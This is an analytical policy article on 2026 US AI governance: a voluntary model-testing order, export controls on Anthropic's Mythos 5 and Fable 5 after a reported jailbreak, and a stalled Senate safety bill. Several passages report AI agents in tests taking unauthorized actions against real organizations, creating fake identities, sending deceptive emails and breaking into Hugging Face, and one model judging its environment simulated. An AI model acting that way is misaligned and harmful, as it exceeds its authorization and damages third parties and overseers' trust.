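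2. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks.

The 30 days in the order come before a model's release to trusted partners, so the public could wait considerably longer. Several news reports instead described them as coming before public release. The tests also cover only hacking. The ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not make a model qualify, although CAISI tests for such abilities separately.

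Most of the order concerns the government's own defenses. Trump told agencies to protect their computer systems against AI-assisted attacks and put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse where government and industry could share information about software flaws and repair them. The Treasury's role puzzled some in the industry, because other agencies have more expertise in cybersecurity. The most likely reason it got the role is Bessent's prominence after the Mythos announcement.

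The bar on licensing is weaker than it sounds. It provides that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security points out that the president could not have created such a requirement without a supporting law, so he gave up little. The clause also doesn't stop agencies from restricting models under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict models from Anthropic.

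Sacks's fear that a voluntary system could become mandatory was reasonable. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, which favors stronger oversight, argues that a mandatory system would need a government test for dangerous abilities. With that test already in place, a later president or Congress would have much less to build.

### Public concern or private access?

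Some observers saw the order as a sign that the White House had begun to take concern about AI seriously. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) attributes the change to Mythos and the approaching midterm elections. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety rules, told NOTUS that the order was "an immense shift" from a year in which the White House had rejected safety as a concern. Conservatives also put pressure on Trump. Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 others urged him in a letter to make the testing of powerful models mandatory. Trump refused to sign, but twelve days later he accepted almost everything he had rejected.

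But the way Trump signed the order doesn't suggest that he was trying to please voters worried about AI. He invited no cameras, and the White House posted that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", which it called government overreach. The order also does nothing about jobs, children or data centers, which worry many voters more directly than software flaws do. It gives the security agencies the early access to models that they wanted. Their alarm explains the order better than the midterms do, though the elections may have made it harder for Trump to do nothing.

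Other observers thought the episode showed that a few rich men who could call the president could have more influence than most of the country. CSIS concluded that technology executives held "an astonishing sway" over the executive branch. Most Americans, including most Trump voters, wanted the government to test models. The day after the cancellation, the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, released a poll of Republicans. It found that 79 percent favored testing before release and 87 percent wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security.

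The phone calls are weaker evidence for this view than they first appear, because they only delayed the order by 12 days and shortened the review. Sacks was also speaking for just one part of the industry, since OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important labs, supported the draft.

Better evidence is that public opinion never got the binding rules voters wanted into the draft. Most Republicans in the institute's poll wanted the government to have the power to block a dangerous model, and Bannon's group wanted mandatory tests. Hassett had briefly seemed to offer something similar, but the White House dropped the idea before Sacks made his call, and with much less publicity. Lobbying may have contributed, but so may Trump's own views and the lack of a law allowing licensing.

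There was also a practical case for shortening the review. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft but conceded that a lab taking part would release its models later than one that didn't. They also cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, who noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. If the government had reviewed each of those for the full 90 days, it would have had about six under review at any time:

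6 models ÷ 90 days × 90 days = 6, compared with 6 ÷ 90 × 30 = 2 under the signed order.

Several agencies would share the work, but they had few people to spare. The German Marshall Fund puts CAISI's staff at 20 to 30 and says the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency had shrunk from 3,400 employees to 2,200.

### Did Anthropic use fear to sell Mythos?

Critics accused Anthropic of marketing by fear, and the charge is plausible. If the company had exaggerated the danger, officials were reacting to marketing. A company that announces its product is too dangerous to sell gets worldwide publicity and suggests that it is ahead of its rivals, and few outsiders have the access to check. Federal agencies and companies did rush to get Mythos, according to CSIS, at a time when the Pentagon was trying to drive Anthropic out of government work. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic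 said it was giving another 150 organizations access. Fear of Mythos also strengthened the case for regulation, which the company had long supported.

Sacks made a narrower complaint. On his podcast in May, he accepted that the concerns about Mythos were legitimate but said "AI ideologues or doomers" were using them to "create a permanent new infrastructure in Washington". He thought government approval was unnecessary because the labs were already keeping such models from the public.

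Outside testing supports that concession. Kahn reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost as capable as Mythos. The finding counts partly against Anthropic, because it means Mythos was less exceptional than the publicity suggested, but it also shows that the hacking ability was real. OpenAI limited its model to selected partners too, although it could have embarrassed Anthropic by releasing it freely and showing that nothing terrible happened.

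In July, the institute saw how later models used such abilities. During its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The testers had given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards, so ordinary users would not have seen the same behavior. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic had invented the danger.

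The government's conduct is also evidence against the charge. Officials who were fighting Anthropic in court had good reason to dismiss its claims as hype, but they didn't. In the spring, according to press reports that Kahn cites, the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. That lost Anthropic potential customers, which a company interested only in publicity is unlikely to have wanted.

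Anthropic benefited from frightening people, and its motives were probably mixed. A sincere company and a cynical one could have made the same announcement, so we can't infer its motives from the publicity alone. Anthropic's factual claims are easier to judge, and the available tests support the main one.

The publicity may have harmed Anthropic as well. Anthropic was in the headlines, and the White House examined the expansion of its program for Mythos more closely than the expansion of OpenAI's program for GPT-5.5, although the two models had similar abilities. Publicity is only one possible reason for the difference, because Mythos came first and was slightly more capable, and the administration already distrusted Anthropic.

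### How the voluntary scheme has worked

The government began influencing releases before the testing scheme existed. On June 26, two weeks after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. The company added that this vetting should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The delay was about 12 days, well within the 30 that Trump's order allows for a review.

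Officials finished the framework around the deadline in early August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on August 3 that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day but would not describe its contents. Attendees included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Nolan writes that the companies at the meeting agreed to the framework, while Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreements. The two accounts are compatible if the companies agreed privately.

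Most of what is known about the framework comes from unnamed people familiar with it. It reportedly covers models that are closed (users cannot download them), state of the art, and a risk to national security. One person told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined the last two criteria. Companies are supposed to submit models that are nearly ready for release, and officials from several agencies review them. During the review, a company has to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it, and limit its own employees' access. The limit on employee access could matter a great deal, because labs often use their strongest models internally for months, and an unreleased model was involved when OpenAI's agents escaped in July.

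The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That exempts the Chinese models that worry Washington most, though Chinese companies probably wouldn't submit them anyway. American makers of open models are unsure whether the omission helps them. They avoid a delay, but customers may prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

Critics on the left and right have said the scheme amounts to licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that OpenAI could not freely refuse a request two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. It warns that a president could secretly delay a company he disliked or favor one in which his family had invested. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation,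 a think tank on the right, described the result as an involuntary approval system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought the scheme could prove "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach.

They have a good case on GPT-5.6. OpenAI wanted to release the model, delayed it at the government's request, and released it after the government agreed. This resembles jawboning, although OpenAI did not mention a threat in its announcement. But one 12-day delay is limited evidence of a permanent licensing system. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without the order the government would still control access, through back channels and with no stable rules. The GPT-5.6 delay came after the order but before the framework, so it may partly reflect that older problem.

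The framework was still secret in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), and the test results are classified, so outsiders can't tell how many models the government has reviewed, whether it has found anything dangerous, or whether any company has refused to take part. Several senators have asked the administration for details. Representative Lori Trahan wants to move the work to a civilian agency, where Congress and the public could question it.

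The secrecy may also affect testing abroad. Conner notes that nobody outside the process knows whether a lab can still share a model with other governments during the review. If labs can't, Britain's institute may have to wait to test their models. Its results have been some of the best public evidence of what Mythos and its rivals can do.

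## Export controls on two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department put export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyber defense, while Fable 5 was for the general public. The administration said Anthropic had refused to deal with a weakness in Fable's safeguards. Critics suspected that officials were still punishing the company for its quarrel with the Pentagon.

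### What Commerce ordered

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the order in a letter to Dario Amodei. The government did not release the letter, but Bloomberg published a copy. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the main passage. Anthropic needed an "individually-validated license" before giving either model to any foreign person, "wherever located", and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. The order covered "deemed exports", in which a company shares controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States, so Anthropic could not let its own foreign employees use the models.

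Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, because it informs one company that it needs a license for something that previously didn't require one. Commerce sends such letters fairly often. In 2022, it used one to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a license. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

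Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick named that risk in the letter, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, but gave Anthropic no evidence for it.

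Commerce's legal authority was uncertain. People who use Fable send requests to Anthropic's servers but never receive the model itself. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that this kind of remote use is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if Commerce already had that power. The regulation on military intelligence covers only particular countries. However, Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities provided a factual basis for the finding of risk.

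### Eighteen days of controls

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Amodei told Lutnick, "This means we can't have the model out," and that Lutnick replied, "That's the point." Officials had no clear legal power to recall an AI model directly, but the export rule had the same effect because Anthropic could not apply it only to foreigners.

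The shutdown also affected allies. A British member of Parliament said British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable. Britain asked for an exemption for its nationals and companies, but the administration refused. In France, former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that other countries could unplug it. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order, according to The Next Web (2026).

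Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington to negotiate. On June 15 they met Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, along with the director of CAISI and the national cyber director, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*. Lutnick then relaxed the controls in two steps.

| Lutnick's letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | License required for any foreign person | License required for any foreign person |
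| June 26 | No license needed for a list of approved organizations or for Anthropic's foreign staff | No change |
| June 30 | No license needed | No license needed |

The June 26 list included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable came back on July 1.

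By then Anthropic had trained a new filter. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the filter blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Lutnick's stated reasons for lifting the controls went beyond the filter. According to Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on releasing current and future models. Commerce could bring the controls back if Anthropic broke those promises. Anthropic also offered government testers early access, staff and computing power. It had a strong reason to settle because it had recently filed to sell shares to the public.

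### The administration's explanation

David Sacks gave the fullest official account on X on June 13. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around the safeguards that separate Fable from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities, and that Amodei refused when officials asked him to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Sacks said the government then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls as soon as Anthropic fixed the weakness. He argued that Anthropic had wanted Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly dismiss a way to access its abilities as minor. He also said it was wrong to link the order to Anthropic's earlier disputes with the government.

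The partner was Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, and that at least five other companies had also called by the next morning. An official said the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. In both accounts, Fable was still online when Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

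Officials probably did not invent the concern, because Amazon had a great deal to lose by damaging Anthropic. It is less clear why Amazon was testing Fable. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that a source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Officials might well have asked because they were worried about a powerful new model, but they might also have been looking for a reason to act against it.

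Semafor reported that the government had a more alarming reason. It suspected that a group linked to China had already used the same technique. Anthropic said the White House never mentioned this during their talks about the weakness. According to Mowshowitz, The Verge later traced the concern to a separate incident some weeks earlier. Chinese access would have been the best argument for withdrawing Fable immediately, so it is odd that officials did not use it to persuade Amodei if they believed it had happened.

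### How serious was the weakness?

Anthropic said the finding was too narrow to justify withdrawing a model with hundreds of millions of users. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow "jailbreaks", which bypass a model's safeguards in specific circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws that Fable found in Amazon's tests. If so, the technique gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere.

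Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but an outside expert also reached it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read Amazon's report. She concluded in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Fable had done ordinary defensive work and that the findings should never have led to export controls. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (Willison, 2026), but Anthropic had chosen her and given her the report, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it.

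Other security professionals agreed with her. By June 14, more than 40 had signed an open letter to Lutnick, including the computer scientist Paul Vixie and the chief executive of the security company Sophos. They wrote that he had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Their expertise lends weight to their view of the harm the controls did, but less to their view of the weakness itself, because they had not read the report they were judging.

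The government's best reply is that the failure of a safeguard matters more than what Fable produced in Amazon's tests. Fable has the same underlying abilities as Mythos, so a technique that produced something harmless in one test might produce something dangerous in another. Mowshowitz, who thinks there was no real weakness, suggests a test using flaws in real software that Mythos can exploit and weaker models can't. Researchers would check whether the reported technique lets someone exploit those flaws with Fable, but no such test is public.

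Commerce's own testers may not have been very worried. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI confirmed this, it would damage the administration's case, but so far Anthropic is the only source.

### Questions from Congress

On June 18, two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick 12 questions and requested a reply by June 26. In their letter, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked for every legal authority behind the order and the technical evaluations that supported it. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested them against the same standard, whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to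 fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access.

Kessler gave the closest thing to a public answer in July, when he testified before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to S&P Global, he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments were the job of CAISI, another part of the department. Yet Semafor had reported that officials told CAISI to stop similar work while they set up the testing process in Trump's June order. Baran writes that reviewers at the National Security Agency had also raised concerns, so the government may have had an assessment from somewhere else, though it has not published one.

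Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that "is informed" letters do not require such a review. This only partly answers the lawmakers' question, which was about Lutnick's other legal ground, the law on emerging technologies. They had cited a provision of that law that requires public notice and consultation between agencies. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

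### Hostility or distrust?

The order of events supports the administration's account of what prompted the decision. According to a source close to the company, Anthropic had told officials several times that it was about to release Fable, and they did not object. Officials acted within a day of hearing from Amazon. If they had been looking for a way to hurt Anthropic, they could have objected before the release. Relations had also been improving. Breaking Defense's *How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency was using an earlier version of Mythos, and that Trump had spoken of being able to work with the company.

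Hegseth was less conciliatory, posting the day after the order that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, told Breaking Defense that the order "smacks of an ongoing vendetta", even if the security concern was legitimate. But Hegseth did not issue the order, and his post shows only that he welcomed it. In the Pentagon case, an official, Emil Michael, wrote a memo that listed Anthropic's press statements among his reasons, but no similar evidence has come to light about this order.

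The scope of the order is the best evidence that it was excessive. A failure in Fable's safeguards was no obvious reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted partners, who had it because it had fewer safeguards. It was even less of a reason to stop Anthropic's foreign engineers from using the models while the company tried to fix the problem. Lutnick lifted these two restrictions first, which suggests that they were not essential. Hostility or haste could explain why they were included.

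Comparison with other labs partly supports each side. An administration official told Axios that no other model reached Mythos's level. Commerce sent no such letter about GPT-5.5, although that model could reproduce the results in Amazon's report and British testers had found it almost as capable as the Mythos model announced in April. However, OpenAI agreed when the government asked it to limit the release of the newer GPT-5.6, and Commerce did not impose controls. Refusing a request may therefore have mattered more than which company refused it. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and it is easier to delay a product than to withdraw one that people already use. A fair test would need another lab to refuse a similar request, and none is known to have done so.

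The evidence is enough to conclude that a genuine warning prompted the order, and that the order was much harsher than the published facts about the weakness justify. It is not enough to determine whether officials would have been gentler with a company they liked. Dean Ball, who briefly worked in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Much of the record also comes from unnamed people with a stake in the outcome, as Tech Policy Press warned at the time. The most likely explanation is distrust on both sides. One source familiar with the government's thinking complained of Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" and said that a pause would have prevented the episode. Even Mowshowitz thinks that Amodei should have taken Fable down first and argued afterwards.

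Officials acted on private calls before the weakness was public, so press coverage of it did not cause the order. Earlier publicity may have mattered more. The programmer Simon Willison, whom Mowshowitz quotes, pointed out that officials without technical training had been hearing for months that models able to "craft cyber attacks" were uniquely dangerous. Anthropic had done much to spread that message when it announced Mythos in April. After the shutdown, complaints from security experts, allies and Congress gave the administration a reason to settle quickly. But Lutnick credited Anthropic's commitments when he lifted the controls, and there is no direct evidence that the complaints changed his mind.

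## A researcher's resignation and the Senate's AI safety bill

Senators were already working on an AI safety bill when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within days, the senators were talking about the bill as if it might soon pass, and one publication reported that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated it. The bill had not become law by December.

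### The summer's incidents

Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI admitted that its own agents were responsible. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the agents did it during an evaluation for which the company had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards. Anthropic then reviewed the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

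Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to Anthropic on August 10 demanding details, and the company replied two weeks later. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" because Anthropic had not released its logs or disclosed how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted environments. The answers it did give also troubled him. The earliest incident dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then concluded that they were simulated. Casar also asked whether Anthropic would hold back training runs, as OpenAI had done with its largest planned one.

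Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's admission. Anthropic might have continued to miss the incidents otherwise, so the admission had an effect before any official acted on it.

### What Coxon wrote

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He said executives shared his fears in private but chose sensible-sounding words for the press. *'A gamble with our lives'* (Hajdari, 2026) quotes more of the thread, in which he wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but thought less careful developers would take their place if they slowed down. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should take. He thought the summer's incidents had made an agreement between American labs on the pace of development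 "more viable", and that such an agreement might have to include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

The announcement had more than 115 million views by the time he spoke to Axios the next day. The Associated Press wrote that his posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X can count the same person more than once, so the true audience was smaller. It was still very large for a researcher few people outside the industry had heard of.

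Not much of the message was new. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all signed a public statement about the risk of extinction. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors, though he worried that it would. In his posts, he warned about where the race was heading but did not expose any particular wrongdoing that senators could investigate.

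The Associated Press report *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) says neither company immediately answered requests for comment. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with the researcher who resigned. Skeptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about catastrophe to make their products seem powerful. David Sacks suggested that someone had orchestrated the resignation.

The best evidence against the marketing theory is that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reports that employees receive their shares only after six months, and that he left two months before then. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticized that company just as harshly. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what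 he wrote, though it does not make his prediction more accurate.

It is harder to rule out that he had help or timed it deliberately. Congress was about to return from its summer recess, and OpenAI began a lobbying push the next day. But someone who sincerely wanted Congress to act would also have chosen that week, so the timing is weak evidence of a plot.

### Did the resignation motivate the bill?

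The claim that the resignation led to the bill comes from *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026), an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. LaCasse wrote that sources had told Semafor the bill "was motivated largely by the resignation". Gold (2026) made a weaker claim in the Semafor story, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, writing that the resignation had "jolted awake" some lawmakers. Gold's sources said the bill was already "in-the-works" and was the only one with a chance before 2027. Two days after Coxon's post, labs and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft.

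The bill's sponsors were Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar and two Republicans, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and majority leader John Thune. Thune and Klobuchar had introduced an earlier AI bill in November 2023, and aides told Roll Call that the new one built on it. In July 2026 Cruz was reportedly considering holding a committee session on AI bills on the 29th (IAPP, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*). On July 30 Klobuchar said that she and Thune would advance their bill "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). Days later Cruz confirmed that the committee would not take up the bill until after the recess. Franklin Square Tech Weekly's *It's the Final Countdown* reported that the senators were still negotiating over mandatory safety tests, government oversight and how companies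 should reduce risks.

So the resignation can't have caused the bill. It may have hurried the senators, but this is uncertain because Semafor's sources thought they might introduce the bill in the week of September 14, and Klobuchar had already said in July that it would come at about that time. Other proposals that drew attention after the resignation also predated it.

| Proposal | First public | What it would do |
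|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill | September 2025 | Have the Energy Department test advanced models for risks such as loss of control |
| Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act | June 2026 | Require plans for catastrophic risks and limit state laws |
| Warner's Secure AI Development Act | July 21, 2026 | Set up testing before deployment and voluntary reporting of incidents |
| Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act | July 23, 2026 | Require a way to shut down powerful models, and let Homeland Security order it |
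| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune's bill | By July 30, 2026 | Impose a duty of care, with government audits and a power to block releases |
| Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 3, 2026 | Ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new regulator sets rules |

The publicity did give these proposals a larger audience. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that warnings from Coxon and other insiders had "breathed new life" into the proposals. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his kill switch bill again and asked Democratic leaders to create a committee on AI if they won the House. This fits Kingdon's account of proposals that wait for a problem.

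### What the bill would have done

The senators did not publish the bill's text, so its terms come from unnamed aides, lobbyists and others who spoke to Reuters. The bill would have applied only to the most capable models and given developers a "duty of care" to prevent catastrophes. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary could have asked a company to prove it was taking reasonable precautions and sent government auditors to test its products. The government could also have blocked the release of a model it considered unsafe, though the company could have challenged this in federal court.

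This would have been a large change, since all federal testing of models was still voluntary. The draft would have given officials the blocking power that most Republicans in the Future of Life Institute's May poll wanted.

Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable". American courts often explain the idea with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A careful person takes a precaution when

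*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of an accident without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. The formula works well for barges, because people know roughly how often they break loose. For an AI catastrophe, the answer depends almost entirely on a guess about *P*. Suppose a model might cause 10 million deaths. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is 10 deaths, and if it is one in ten thousand, the expected loss is 1,000. A company could call a costly delay unreasonable on the first estimate and would find that much harder on the second.

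Whoever tests the models therefore strongly influences what the duty requires. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes control of the tests as the main dispute. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

The bill might not have covered the kind of incident that had alarmed people over the summer. Cruz wrote on X that he was working on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", and did not mention hacking or agents escaping control. He had said by June 2025 that he was interested only in light regulation of AI, according to Axios' *Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations* (2025), and he had sponsored that year's failed moratorium on state AI laws. The new bill would have done part of what the moratorium was meant to do, by stopping states from enforcing their own laws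 on certain risks from AI models.

Governor Newsom of California had just signed two AI bills, which gave opponents of preemption more to defend. Under the bills, the state will choose independent organizations to assess new frontier models and keep a register of AI auditors. A federal law could have made such measures pointless before they started in 2028 and 2029.

### OpenAI and Anthropic lobby

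On September 9, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, published a post calling for mandatory national safety rules. The company also emailed congressional offices, urging them to "act now", according to a Punchbowl News report that LaCasse cites. "The AI policy window is open, for now," Lehane wrote. "We intend to use it." Kingdon had used "policy window" to mean a short period when a proposal can succeed.

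OpenAI had several reasons to want a law. State attorneys general were investigating it, and federal rules that replaced some state ones would have made its obligations more predictable. Supporting a law would also have made it look responsible after a bad summer. Its concern may also have been sincere, since its own agents had attacked another company. But a lab can support a law in general and still work to weaken it, and OpenAI did not say in the post how much power the government should have to block a release.

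Anthropic, which had long asked for regulation, reportedly helped delay the bill. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, a summary of another Punchbowl report, says the three senators had nearly agreed on a proposal when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The company wanted the bill to require labs to publicly disclose the risks of their systems. It objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions, court orders to stop doing something.

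Critics who accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture could fairly point to this. Anthropic asked for disclosure, which it already practiced more than most labs, and resisted a power that could have stopped its products. But it also had reason to distrust the Commerce Department, which had forced it to take two models offline in June without publishing any evidence. Public disclosure would also have let outsiders check both the labs and the government. The report relies on unnamed sources, so it is unclear how much of the delay Anthropic caused.

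### How the talks stalled

The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats, so at least seven Democrats had to support it even if every Republican did. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the talks and publicly raised concerns the day after Coxon resigned. Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, published on September 11, reported that the senators were already arguing again about how far the bill should go.

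Advocates of regulation also wanted more. On September 16 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), called for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The last demand conflicted directly with the draft.

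Republican leaders were the larger obstacle. President Trump said on September 14 that the government already had enough power over AI companies, which suggested he would not sign a new law. He dismissed the fear of AI taking over as a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson preferred to let the companies regulate themselves, and the House was about to leave for six weeks. Thune still thought his bill was the "right approach" but publicly questioned whether it would get "any traction". Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch.

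John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate to pass a narrower bill without a vote, a request that any one senator could block. The bill would require a kill switch controlled by the companies themselves. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably after it too.

By September 29, the day Trump announced the labs' voluntary accord, the talks had stalled. Cruz said the senators still had no bipartisan agreement and the committee could not consider the bill until the "lame duck" session between the election and January (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one about electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds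 us all’* (2026). Voters are more familiar with higher electricity bills than with rogue agents.

Congress had still passed no AI safety law by early December. After the Democrats won the House, Londono (2026) wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a piece for the libertarian Cato Institute, that many new members wanted strict rules but would have to get them past a presidential veto. Londono saw this as a chance for a lighter law that both sides could accept. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, and neither party is close to holding that many seats.

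### Why this warning got a response

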